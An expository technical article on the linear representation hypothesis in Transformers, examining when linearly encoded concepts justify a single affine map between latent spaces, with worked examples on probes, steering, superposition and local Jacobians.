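# Linear encoding of concepts in Transformers and the use of a single affine map for their latent spaces

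## What the claim says and the argument built on it

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions, or more generally as linear subspaces, in the spaces of their internal activations. A concept here is any property of the input that researchers look for in those activations, such as the sentiment of a review or the month a sentence mentions. Most recent work on the hypothesis concerns Transformers, the kind of neural network used in large language models.

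The hypothesis matters in practice because many methods for interpreting or altering these models apply one fixed matrix, often with a constant vector added, to every activation. This seems justified if concepts lie along linear subspaces, but the strength of the justification depends on which version of the hypothesis is true. Researchers have used the name for several quite different claims.

### Activations, flat sets and maps

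A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and all the layers read from it and add to it. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that layer, and the layer's latent space is the vector space containing these activations.

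In Stanford slides, Işık (2026) illustrates the MLP with the name Michael Jordan. One matrix tests the vector for features such as "Michael", "Jordan" and the two together, and a nonlinear function sets negative results to zero. A second matrix then produces a feature for playing basketball, which the layer adds to the running vector. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) writes the probability of the next word y after the text x as proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x) is the final vector and γ(y) is the stored vector for y.

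Suppose a latent space had only two dimensions, so that each activation was a point (h₁, h₂). The points (t, 2t), for every number t, form a line through the origin. That line is a linear subspace. The points (t, 2t + 3) form the same line moved up by three units. This is an affine subspace, which is also flat but does not have to pass through the origin. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, focuses on affine subspaces because they are the most general flat shape that fits all the concepts it covers.

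Maps can also be linear or affine. A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix A. For example, the map that sends (h₁, h₂) to (2h₁, h₂) doubles the width of everything on the sheet. An affine map also adds a fixed vector b, giving Ah + b. An example is the map that sends (h₁, h₂) to (2h₁ + 1, h₂ − 3). If the matrix is invertible, straight lines stay straight and a subspace keeps its dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that angles and lengths generally change. Two spaces can therefore match perfectly under an affine map even when directions that are perpendicular in one are not perpendicular in the other.

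The map that sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₂ + h₁²) is not affine. It bends the horizontal axis into a parabola, so no single matrix and vector can reproduce it. Near any one point, though, an affine map comes close. Around the origin, the best affine approximation leaves every point where it is. Around (3, 0), the best one sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₂ + 6h₁ − 9), which is off by nine units at the origin. The matrix in each approximation is the Jacobian, the table of the map's first derivatives at that point. For this map, the Jacobian changes from point to point, as does the slope of the parabola. The line that best fits the parabola at a given point is its tangent line, and the equivalent in higher dimensions is the tangent space.

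Below, "local geometry" means tangent spaces and Jacobians. A local map is fitted to the neighbourhood of a single activation. A global map uses the same parameters for every input, following the definition in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026). The parabola shows how a global map loses accuracy where the geometry is curved. The hypothesis is so attractive because this loss disappears if the geometry is flat.

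### The hypothesis and its versions

The idea is older than the Transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". A single direction appeared to encode gender across different pairs of words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe word vectors got 75% of such analogies right in their original report but under 30% on a larger, later benchmark. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) with a stronger claim, the "linear subspace hypothesis", which holds that one linear subspace contains all of the information about a concept.

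The present name spread after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stated the idea for neural networks in general. Lee and colleagues found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In the 2022 formulation, each feature (the usual word in this literature for a concept that a network represents) has its own direction W. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, and the strengths are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text.

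Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition conflated two ideas. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single direction. The second is mathematical linearity, meaning that features combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considers linearity more fundamental. It allows features that need several dimensions, such as the circles on which the days of the week lie in some models, though it restricts their shapes. It also excludes some features that lie along a direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which finds no consensus on the right formulation, describes features whose position along a direction encodes a value, such as a coordinate. These don't fit the mathematical definition because doubling a coordinate gives a different place rather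 than a greater intensity of the same feature.

Versions of the claim differ in how many features they cover. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses have linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them do. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and warned against inferring the strong form from the weak one, as researchers do when they find directions for some features and come to treat those features as typical. A search for directions turns up the features that have them, so even many successes are little evidence about what share of features lack one.

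Park and colleagues classified the literature differently, by how a researcher would show that a concept is linear. They start with concepts with two values, such as male/female or English/French, and pairs of words or texts that differ only in one such concept.

- *Subspace.* The differences between paired vectors all lie along one line. The step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and points the same way.
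- *Measurement.* A linear probe, meaning a linear classifier or regression trained on activations, can predict the concept. For a choice between two outputs such as "king" and "queen", the log-odds are a linear function of λ(x).
- *Intervention.* Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves alone other concepts that can vary independently of it. The output switches from English to French, say, while a king remains a king. Researchers call this kind of alteration steering.

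Under their definitions, Park and colleagues prove that the subspace property implies measurement when it holds among the word vectors γ(y), and intervention when it holds among the text vectors λ(x). The three properties are therefore related but not interchangeable. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with cat-strength c and happy-strength s then has the activation (c + s, s). To recover c, a probe has to compute h₁ − h₂, so its weights are (1, −1), which is not the direction in which the model stores "cat". These weights recover c exactly but make a poor steering vector. Since (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), adding it to the activation raises "cat" by two but also lowers "happy" by one.

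Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, build their theory on this gap. They split the hypothesis into linear representation (the model embeds features linearly in its activations) and linear accessibility (a linear function can decode them). Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the algebra. Suppose an affine map x ↦ Ax + b, with A invertible, takes one latent space onto another. A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so b cancels and v becomes Av. A probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same readings. Because both are lists of the same length in code, it is easy to forget that they behave differently. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as a family of claims, and hold that evidence for one does not automatically support another.

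### Making the claim testable

The hypothesis has so many versions that it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. The strong form covers all features, so one clear counterexample refutes it, at least if "all" is meant literally. Lee and colleagues observe that the weak form, which covers only some features, is much harder to refute, because a defender can always reply that the feature that failed was never one of them. They propose that researchers stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general, and that a testable claim must name the model, the layer (or other location in the model), the feature and the data.

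Each item on that list can affect the result. The GloVe results depended on the data. The feature must be specified because a familiar label can cover several features. Park and colleagues asked whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", whereas researchers at Anthropic studied gender bias in sentences about a nurse, and success with one does not establish the other. The layer matters because the proofs of Park and colleagues apply only to the final vector λ(x), while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. The model matters because its successor will have a new latent space, in which old results may or may not hold.

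Lee and colleagues also distinguish between representation formation and representation use. Formation means that the concept can be decoded from the model's activations. They define a feature as linearly represented at a layer if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that Wh + b predicts the feature with an average loss of at most ε over the chosen data, where h is the activation and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. Use means that the model relies on the decoded information. To show use, a researcher must make a specified change to the activation and observe the matching change in the model's output. Decoding alone cannot show this, since information may be present in an activation without any later layer using it.

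The definition of formation already contains a global affine map, with one W and one b for the whole dataset, but that map predicts only a single feature. A probe can predict sentiment almost perfectly and still leave the rest of the activation unexplained, including how it varies from one kind of text to another. Much of the trouble with the wider argument comes from the difference between predicting one property of an activation and describing all of it.

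### From linear concepts to a single affine map

Set out as premises, the reasoning that leads from the hypothesis to one affine map is short:

1. Transformers encode abstract concepts along linear subspaces of latent space.
2. These concepts account for most of what matters in the activations.
3. So one affine map can replace the local geometry everywhere.

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fit maps between separately trained language models and come close to stating the full argument. They write that if concepts are directions, a rotation and a uniform scaling are "in principle sufficient to align two coordinate systems" that encode the same concepts in different orientations. They go from the argument's first line to its third without stating the second. They also reject more flexible maps because a nonlinear map could warp each region of the space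 separately and force a match that was not there. That is a good reason to test an affine map, but it gives no reason to expect that one will fit.

The same reasoning appears elsewhere in milder forms. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) uses the hypothesis as the theoretical basis for why its methods, including steering, work. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) treats linear features as a reason to trust dimensionality reduction, which compresses activations to a few coordinates so that they can be plotted. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the papers that mention the hypothesis use it to justify linear tools, often without testing it for the layer and features they study. The results of such papers still stand as observations about particular models, but the argument that a linear tool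 was the right one to use is weaker.

Premise 1 is safe as long as it means the weak form. Premise 2 is much stronger, and "what matters" is ambiguous. It could mean what accounts for most of the variation among activations, or what most affects the model's output. These can differ, because a feature might account for little of the variation and still determine the next word. It is also unclear whether everything a model can do depends on a represented concept. Smith borrows the idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A network might move a chess knight correctly through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any direction in latent space that represents the rule about knights. A list of concept directions, however long, would then omit whatever such circuits contribute to the activations.

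The catalogues are far from complete. Researchers build them with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Olah reported in *Circuits Updates* that one with 13 million features included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model under study, Anthropic's Claude, could answer questions about individual small coffee shops there. Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. They may all be linear, in which case premise 2 would still stand, but for now that is an extrapolation from the features already found.

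The conclusion is also ambiguous, because the map's input and output spaces are not specified. In practice, researchers mean one of three different maps.

The hypothesis most directly supports an affine map from concept values to activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) states the hypothesis as the existence of a fixed matrix that turns a list of concept values into an activation, and adding a constant vector gives an affine map. Recovering the concept values from an activation is harder. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations as sparse combinations of concept vectors from a dictionary, meaning that only a few are present at a time. The dictionary may hold many more concepts than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. In one toy model of Elhage and colleagues, five sparse features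 share a plane by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so projecting onto one also picks up about 31% of its neighbour, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out the interference. In this case, no affine map can recover all the concept values from the activation, even though an affine map produces the activation from those values.

A map from one layer to another, by contrast, has to approximate the computation the model does in between. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) uses a matrix computed from the model's derivatives to map a word's activation in a middle layer to the final activation of a related word, such as another form of the same verb. The J-lens, a method that *How to track your tangent space* analyses, goes further and uses a single linear map for all inputs. That map is the Jacobian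 of the computation from a given layer to the last one, averaged over inputs. The method thus applies step 3 by replacing each input's local matrix with a shared one.

Linear encoding at both layers does not guarantee that such a map exists. Suppose, along the lines of Işık's example, that the basketball feature should be active only when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present. An affine function of the two name features that gives zero when neither or only one is present must also give zero when both are. So even if all three features have their own directions, no affine map can compute the basketball feature from the two name features alone.

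The last map goes from one model to another. Armstrong and colleagues write it as h_S ≈ W h_T + b, where h_T is an activation in a "teacher" model and h_S is the corresponding activation in a "student". This map does not have to imitate any computation, but it does require the two models to match in which concepts they have and how strongly a given text evokes them. The hypothesis does not guarantee this, because two models could differ in either respect even if each encoded all of its concepts linearly. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also assume that models trained on largely overlapping text compress the same regularities of language, and so build compatible spaces.

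## When linear encoding implies that one affine map will do

Algebra settles part of the argument before any experiment. Take the most favourable case, in which two latent spaces encode exactly the same concepts without error. They could belong to two models or to two layers of one model. For any text, let z be the list of its concept values, such as how positive it is and how much it concerns cats. The two activations are then

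h = a + Cz and g = b + Dz.

Each column of C is the direction that represents one concept in the first space, and the matching column of D represents the same concept in the second. The constants a and b are the activations of a text in which no concept is active. For the argument to hold, one affine map must take h to g for every text.

### Independent directions

Such a map exists if the columns of C are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. Different concept values then always produce different activations, and a matrix can recover the values. This matrix is the pseudoinverse C⁺ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, which undoes C in the sense that C⁺Cz = z. Applying it to h − a gives z = C⁺(h − a), and putting this into the formula for g gives

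g = b + DC⁺(h − a).

The right-hand side is an affine map of h. It is exact for every text, and the columns of D do not have to be independent.

Suppose again that a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), so that a text with cat-strength c and happy-strength s has the activation (c + s, s). A second model has three dimensions and stores "cat" along (0, 2, 0) and "happy" along (1, 0, 1), so its activation for the same text is (s, 2c, s). The map from (h₁, h₂) to (h₂, 2h₁ − 2h₂, h₂) turns the first activation into the second for all values of c and s.

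Real activations h also contain a remainder e that no listed concept explains, and the map adds DC⁺e to its prediction. This error is small when the concept directions are well separated and can be large when they are nearly parallel. If the model had stored "happy" along (1, 0.1), recovering "cat" would require computing h₁ − 10h₂, and an error of 0.1 in h₂ would change the result by 1.

The more serious obstacle is that a space cannot have more independent directions than dimensions, and concepts probably far outnumber dimensions. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* therefore assumes independence only for the concepts that differ within pairs of texts, rather than for the whole matrix. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels whatever the two texts share. A space with a thousand or so dimensions has room for many differing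 concepts.

The same device gives a partial version of the derivation above. One matrix can correctly predict how g changes when h changes, as long as only those concepts vary. But the map may still need a different constant for each kind of text, because concepts that stay fixed within a pair also contribute to both activations, and their contribution differs between, say, a pair of restaurant reviews and a pair of legal documents.

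### What superposition breaks

Suppose that concepts do outnumber dimensions, and that some affine map Mh + c nevertheless takes h to g for every text. A text with no active concept has h = a and g = b, which fixes the constant at c = b − Ma. What remains is the condition MCz = Dz. If the concepts can vary freely, this means

MC = D.

M must send each concept's direction in the first space to the same concept's direction in the second. If the columns of C are independent, M = DC⁺ does this. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some combination of the columns of C, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Since a matrix sends zero to zero, M can exist only if the same combination of the columns of D also adds up to zero.

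Three concepts in a plane are enough for this to happen. Suppose their directions are unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the first space and at 0, 90 and 180 degrees in the second, and a text with no active concept sits at the origin in both. The vectors sum to zero in the first space and to (0, 1) in the second. Both spaces encode the same three concepts along straight lines, but no matrix can map the first set of vectors to the second, because it would have to send zero to (0, 1).

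A constant shift does not help, because the data include a text with no active concept. If every text had exactly one concept active at strength one, the data would consist of three points in each space, and an affine map with the constant (0, 1/3) would match them perfectly. But that map sends the origin to (0, 1/3), and a text with no active concept belongs at (0, 0). The map also fails when strengths vary, since it sends the first concept at strength two to (2, −1/3) instead of (2, 0). A researcher who fitted the map only to texts with one concept at strength one would see neither failure, which is one reason the coverage of the data matters when comparing models.

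A nonlinear step can still recover the concepts from the first space in some cases, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* using the same arrangement of three directions. When only one concept is active, projecting onto its own direction gives its strength, and projecting onto the other two gives negative numbers. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers all three values exactly. But no method can distinguish a text in which all three concepts are equally active from one in which none is, because the three equal contributions cancel.

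As long as no more than two concepts are active at once, there is an exact map from the first space to the second. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and an activation inside a sector can only come from the two concepts at its edges, so each sector has its own matrix. Between 0 and 120 degrees, a step of (1, 0) in the first space corresponds to a step of (1, 0) in the second, but between 120 and 240 degrees it corresponds to (1, −1). Therefore, no single affine map is exact in all three sectors.

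For an affine map, the problem does not fade when concepts are rarely active together. In another example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Such readouts are usually scored by R², the share of the variance they explain, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. The best affine readout of either feature has an R² of 0.5, whatever p is. The nonlinear readout reaches 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when each feature is active in 1% of texts.

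How much a map between two spaces loses depends on how differently they arrange their concepts. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work this out for concept values that are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance. The best matrix is then

Ŵ = DCᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹,

and its R² is 1 − ‖D − ŴC‖²/‖D‖², where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. For the three directions in the plane this comes to 8/9, or about 0.89. The two spaces disagree about only one combination of concepts, and the map gets the rest right.

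Heavier compression makes the affine fit much worse. If two spaces of m dimensions each hold the same n concepts in unrelated random directions, the R² falls roughly in proportion to m/n. For 1,000 concepts in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.1. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, compression sometimes made pairs of networks that shared all their features score lower than less compressed pairs that shared only some.

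Random directions are close to a worst case, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and two models trained on similar text may well arrange their concepts in similar ways. So they also trained pairs of small networks, from different random initializations, to compress and recover the same features. The R² between raw activations still fell as compression increased. When they instead predicted one network's activations from the features recovered from the other, R² stayed near 1 until compression became too severe for recovery. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) also reports that alignment scores in toy models typically rise after a sparse autoencoder separates the overlapping features. A poor affine fit between two models is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things.

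### Shared analogies and shared similarities

The condition MC = D is hard to check in a real model because nobody has the full list of concepts, but researchers can check relations among the concepts they do have. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the condition in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. If each concept has a vector v in the first space and a vector w in the second, a linear map that takes every v to its w exists if and only if every linear relation among the v's also holds among the corresponding w's. For instance, if the vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes" in the first space, the same must be true in the second.

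An affine map can add a constant, so it only has to preserve relations whose coefficients sum to zero. Analogies such as "king − man + woman − queen = 0" meet this condition, since their coefficients are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The coefficients of the zebra relation don't sum to zero, so an affine map can break it.

Two spaces can share an analogy even when no affine map takes the first to the second, as a small example from Gideoni and colleagues shows. Four concepts lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and at (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) in a plane. The analogy holds in both spaces because the step from the first concept to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth. On the line, the fourth concept is four times the first, but (4, 2) is not four times (1, 1), so no linear map takes the line to the plane. Adding a constant does not help, because an affine map keeps equal steps equal.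 The steps from the first concept to the second and from the second to the third are equal on the line, but in the plane they are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The second coordinate could stand for information that is irrelevant to the analogy and absent from the first space, such as the lighting in a photograph.

Gideoni and colleagues prove that if every pair of concept vectors has the same dot product in both spaces, then a linear map between the spaces exists and preserves distances. Requiring equal dot products is much stronger than requiring that a linear map exist, since a map that stretched some directions would change the dot products.

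They apply these results to vision and text models, and conclude that no linear map can align the two. Their test set has 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. For each analogy, they computed a vector for the missing concept and counted a success if the right answer was among the ten concepts nearest to that vector. All the text models succeeded more than 75% of the time, and all the vision models less than 45%. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model organise concepts differently. But the theorem concerns exact relations, and even the text models satisfy analogies only approximately. The success rates suggest that a linear map would be rough, but don't show whether it would be too rough to use.

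### When every shift is additive

Much of the evidence for linear encoding comes as shifts. Making a text French instead of English, for example, seems to add about the same vector whatever the text is about. Suppose this were true of every concept without exception. Let q be the unknown map from concept values to activations, and let p(δ) be the vector that a change of δ in the concept values adds:

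q(z + δ) = q(z) + p(δ) for all z and δ.

Making a change δ and then a change ε has the same result as making both at once, so p(δ + ε) = p(δ) + p(ε). The only continuous functions with this property are linear. Setting z = 0 in q(z + δ) = q(z) + p(δ) gives q(δ) = q(0) + p(δ), so the encoding q is affine if shifts of every size and direction are additive. If p(δ + ε) instead differs from p(δ) + p(ε) by at most η for every pair of shifts, then p is within η of a function that has the property exactly.

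*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* reaches the same result through derivatives. If q(z + δ) and q(z) always differ by a constant, the Jacobian of q is the same at z + δ as at z. The paper argues from this that the second derivatives of q vanish, which would make q affine. It also proves the converse, that an affine encoding makes every shift additive, and concludes that either property can serve as the definition of "linear".

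The equivalence is less secure when there are only finitely many shifts. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) studies this case, using the example of an agent that nudges balls around a scene. Its proof that the map is affine assumes that the shifts span the whole space, that the map is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series around each point), and that the map satisfies a more technical regularity condition on its second derivatives.

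The result fails without that last condition. For example, the function q(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz) is analytic and rises by exactly 1 whenever z rises by 1, but it is not affine because it oscillates around a straight line. A steering experiment that switches a concept fully on or off tests a single step size, so it could not detect this kind of oscillation.

Even a perfect result here would establish h = a + Cz for only one space. The same result for a second space would establish g = b + Dz, but an affine map from the first space to the second would still require a matrix M such that MC = D.

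### How far a local map reaches

When no global map exists, a local one may still do well near the activation where a researcher fitted it. How near depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes. Let F be the true map from one latent space to another, and let J₀ be its Jacobian at an activation h₀. Suppose that between any two points the Jacobian changes by at most L times their distance. Then for any step δ of length r,

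‖F(h₀ + δ) − F(h₀) − J₀δ‖ ≤ ½Lr².

*Refresh or Realize?* (2026) proves this bound by following the straight path from h₀ to h₀ + δ. After a fraction s of the path, the distance from h₀ is sr, so the Jacobian differs from J₀ by at most Lsr. Since the whole path has length r, the error grows with s at a rate of at most Lsr². Integrating from s = 0 to s = 1 gives a total error of at most ½Lr².

The map that bends a line into a parabola, from (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₂ + h₁²), has L = 2. Three units from the point where it was fitted, a local affine map can be wrong by up to ½ × 2 × 3² = 9. The affine approximation fitted at (3, 0) has exactly this error at the origin. Halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter, and guaranteeing an error of at most t requires staying within √(2t/L) of the fitting point.

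*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proves the same bound for interventions inside a language model. There, L depends on which sites in the network the researcher alters, so a step size that is safe at one set of sites may not be safe at another. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared a Transformer layer's true response with the Jacobian's prediction for perturbations up to half the size of a reference vector. For perturbations below a tenth of the vector's size, the error was consistently around 5%.

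An affine map has the same Jacobian everywhere, its matrix A. A can replace all the local maps only if it is close to the true Jacobian wherever activations occur, which requires that Jacobian to be nearly constant there. If A and the true Jacobian never differ by more than η, the prediction error grows by at most η per unit of distance from a point where the prediction is exact.

Predicting a function's outputs is easier than matching its local behaviour. For example, x + 0.001 sin(1000x) stays within 0.001 of the line y = x, but its slope varies between 0 and 2. A single affine map would predict its value almost perfectly but would be useless for predicting the effect of a tiny change in x. A global map can therefore have a high R² and still have the wrong Jacobian.

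An exact linear description of each input does not imply that one affine map will do for all inputs either. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds, for any input sequence, a matrix that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, but only at that input. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared Jacobians across prompts on related subjects, such as dogs. The Jacobians stretched space by similar amounts, but their alignment with one another was only around 0.5, so the Jacobian was only partly constant even among similar prompts.

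A researcher who wants one map anyway can fit it by least squares or average the local Jacobians, as the J-lens does. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. The least-squares matrix is Cov(F(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹, where Cov is covariance. It equals the average Jacobian when the activations are Gaussian, but for other distributions the two can differ widely. For example, if x is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the average slope of x² is 2, while the least-squares line has slope 4.

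Even the better of the two matrices cannot capture curvature. If x follows a bell curve centred on zero, both methods give x² a slope of zero, and the resulting flat line explains none of its variance. Each tangent line is accurate near its own point, but the slopes average to zero. Yan and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the error that remains after the best affine fit. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, they found that both this error and the gap between the two matrices shrank as the starting layer got closer to the last one. This fits the idea that a global map works best when it replaces little computation.

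### Lying in a plane and being flat

The hypothesis places concepts in linear subspaces, but the activations within a subspace can still form a curved set, such as a circle in a plane. Whether the curvature matters depends on the map that has to act on the activations.

Suppose one model represents the time of day as a point (cos θ, sin θ) on a 24-hour dial, and another represents it on a 12-hour dial, where the hand turns twice as fast, as (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). Near midnight, where θ = 0, the affine map from (x, y) to (4x − 3, 2y) approximates this doubling with an error of less than 0.001 anywhere on the 10-degree arc from 11:40 p.m. to 12:20 a.m. At noon, the point is (−1, 0) on the 24-hour dial and (1, 0) on the 12-hour dial, but the map gives (−7, 0), an error of eight units on a circle of radius one.

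The map still fails when it is fitted to the whole day. Times twelve hours apart are opposite points on the 24-hour dial but the same point on the 12-hour dial. An affine map b + Mx sends opposite points x and −x to b + Mx and b − Mx. Both should equal the same target t, so their squared errors add up to 2‖b − t‖² + 2‖Mx‖², and any nonzero M increases the total error. With times spread evenly over the day, the best affine map therefore predicts the centre of the dial for every input, and its R² is exactly 0, although both models encode the time in a two-dimensional linear subspace.

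If both models had used 24-hour dials with midnight in different places, a rotation would have matched them perfectly. Yao and colleagues therefore count circles as compatible with linearity, as long as the claim is about the plane that contains the circle. An affine map fails for the clocks because (cos θ, sin θ) and (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) are different concept values. The derivation with C⁺ assumed that both models encode the same values, and finding a linear subspace in each model separately does not establish this.

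*How to track your tangent space* gives a local test for distinguishing straight from curved encodings. If a concept is encoded along a ray from the origin, strengthening it moves its vector further along the ray, so the vector lies in its own tangent space. On a circle centred at the origin, the tangent is perpendicular to the vector, so projecting the vector onto the tangent gives zero. The test is only approximate, because it depends on where the origin is and because the projection can be nonzero for other curved shapes.

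According to the same paper, if every concept has a ray and only a few concepts are active at once, the activations form many flat pieces that meet at edges, somewhat like a honeycomb. Each piece has its own tangent space, just as each sector of the plane had its own matrix. So even a perfectly linear dictionary gives a space that is only flat in pieces, and a single affine map still has to fit all of them. We would have to measure real activations to know how curved they are beyond this.

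### What an affine match carries over

If the conditions hold and an affine map with an invertible matrix takes one latent space to another, the map preserves straight lines, dimension, parallels, midpoints and the way subspaces intersect. Analogies therefore survive, because an analogy consists of two steps that are parallel and equally long. Angles can change a great deal. For example, tripling the first coordinate turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only about 37 degrees apart.

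Yao and colleagues organise these facts with three nested groups of maps. The chosen group determines which spaces count as the same, and a finding carries over from one of these spaces to another only if every map in the group leaves it unchanged.

| Allowed maps | What they preserve | Examples of measures that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Lines, parallels, dimension, intersections | Exact rank, dimension of the overlap between subspaces |
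| Similarity: rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, shift | Angles and ratios of distances as well | Cosine between two directions, nearest neighbours |
| Isometry: rotation or reflection, shift | Lengths and distances as well | Norms, size of a steering vector, reconstruction error |

An affine match is therefore not enough for many common measures. For example, a steering strength that works in one space may be too high or too low in the other. Shared dot products, as in the work of Gideoni and colleagues, would justify carrying over such findings because they guarantee an isometry.

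The choice of group matters even inside a single model. Attention takes dot products between a "query" vector from one token and "key" vectors from others. Yao and colleagues point out that in standard attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged. The model then computes the same function, but the angles between its keys can be quite different. These angles therefore depend on the particular weights and need not be determined by the function the model computes.

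Allowing more maps also makes a match easier to find, sometimes so easy that the match is uninformative. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Kornblith and colleagues that a measure unaffected by invertible linear changes cannot distinguish between any two latent spaces if each has at least as many dimensions as there are sampled texts and its activations are linearly independent. With 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 texts, a linear map can fit even random targets perfectly, so it must be tested on new texts to find out whether the two spaces have anything in common.

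## Theorems about why concepts might be encoded linearly

Several theorems give reasons why a Transformer would encode concepts linearly. Some start from how models are trained, others from how one part of a network uses another's output. A few assume one linear property and derive a second from it.

A theorem that only guarantees a linear readout, meaning that a linear probe can recover the concept, does not guarantee a linear encoding. Suppose a model stored the sentiment s of a review as the activation (s, s²). The probe (1, 0) would read s perfectly, but the activations would lie on a parabola. Raising s from 0 to 1 would take a step of (1, 1), and raising it from 1 to 2 would take a step of (1, 3), so no fixed steering vector would raise s by 1 for every review.

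### What the output layer leaves undetermined

To get probabilities, the softmax function in the output layer exponentiates the dot products λ(x)ᵀγ(y) and divides by their total. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β. Replace each word vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, and each text vector λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x). The new dot product is

λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β.

The last term is the same for every word, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total, and no probability changes. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that training can determine the word vectors at best up to an invertible affine map. When the word vectors change by such a map, the text vectors change by the matching linear map.

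Affine maps need not preserve angles, so two versions of a model could give identical answers to every prompt even if the directions for "French" and "female" are perpendicular in only one of them. How freely the representations can be recoded without changing the answers depends on the part of the network. Yao and colleagues note, for instance, that recoding the queries and keys of attention leaves the residual stream unchanged, so that particular freedom is no reason to distrust angles in the residual stream.

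### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues look for a meaningful notion of angle. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They assume the subspace property, so that a concept W has one direction, γ_W, among the word vectors and another, λ_W, among the text vectors. The direction γ_W gives a linear probe. The softmax total cancels in the log-odds between two paired words, leaving λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), which is a positive multiple of λ(x)ᵀγ_W. The direction λ_W works for steering because λ_Wᵀγ_W is positive and λ_Wᵀγ_Z is zero for every concept Z that is causally separable from W, as they prove.

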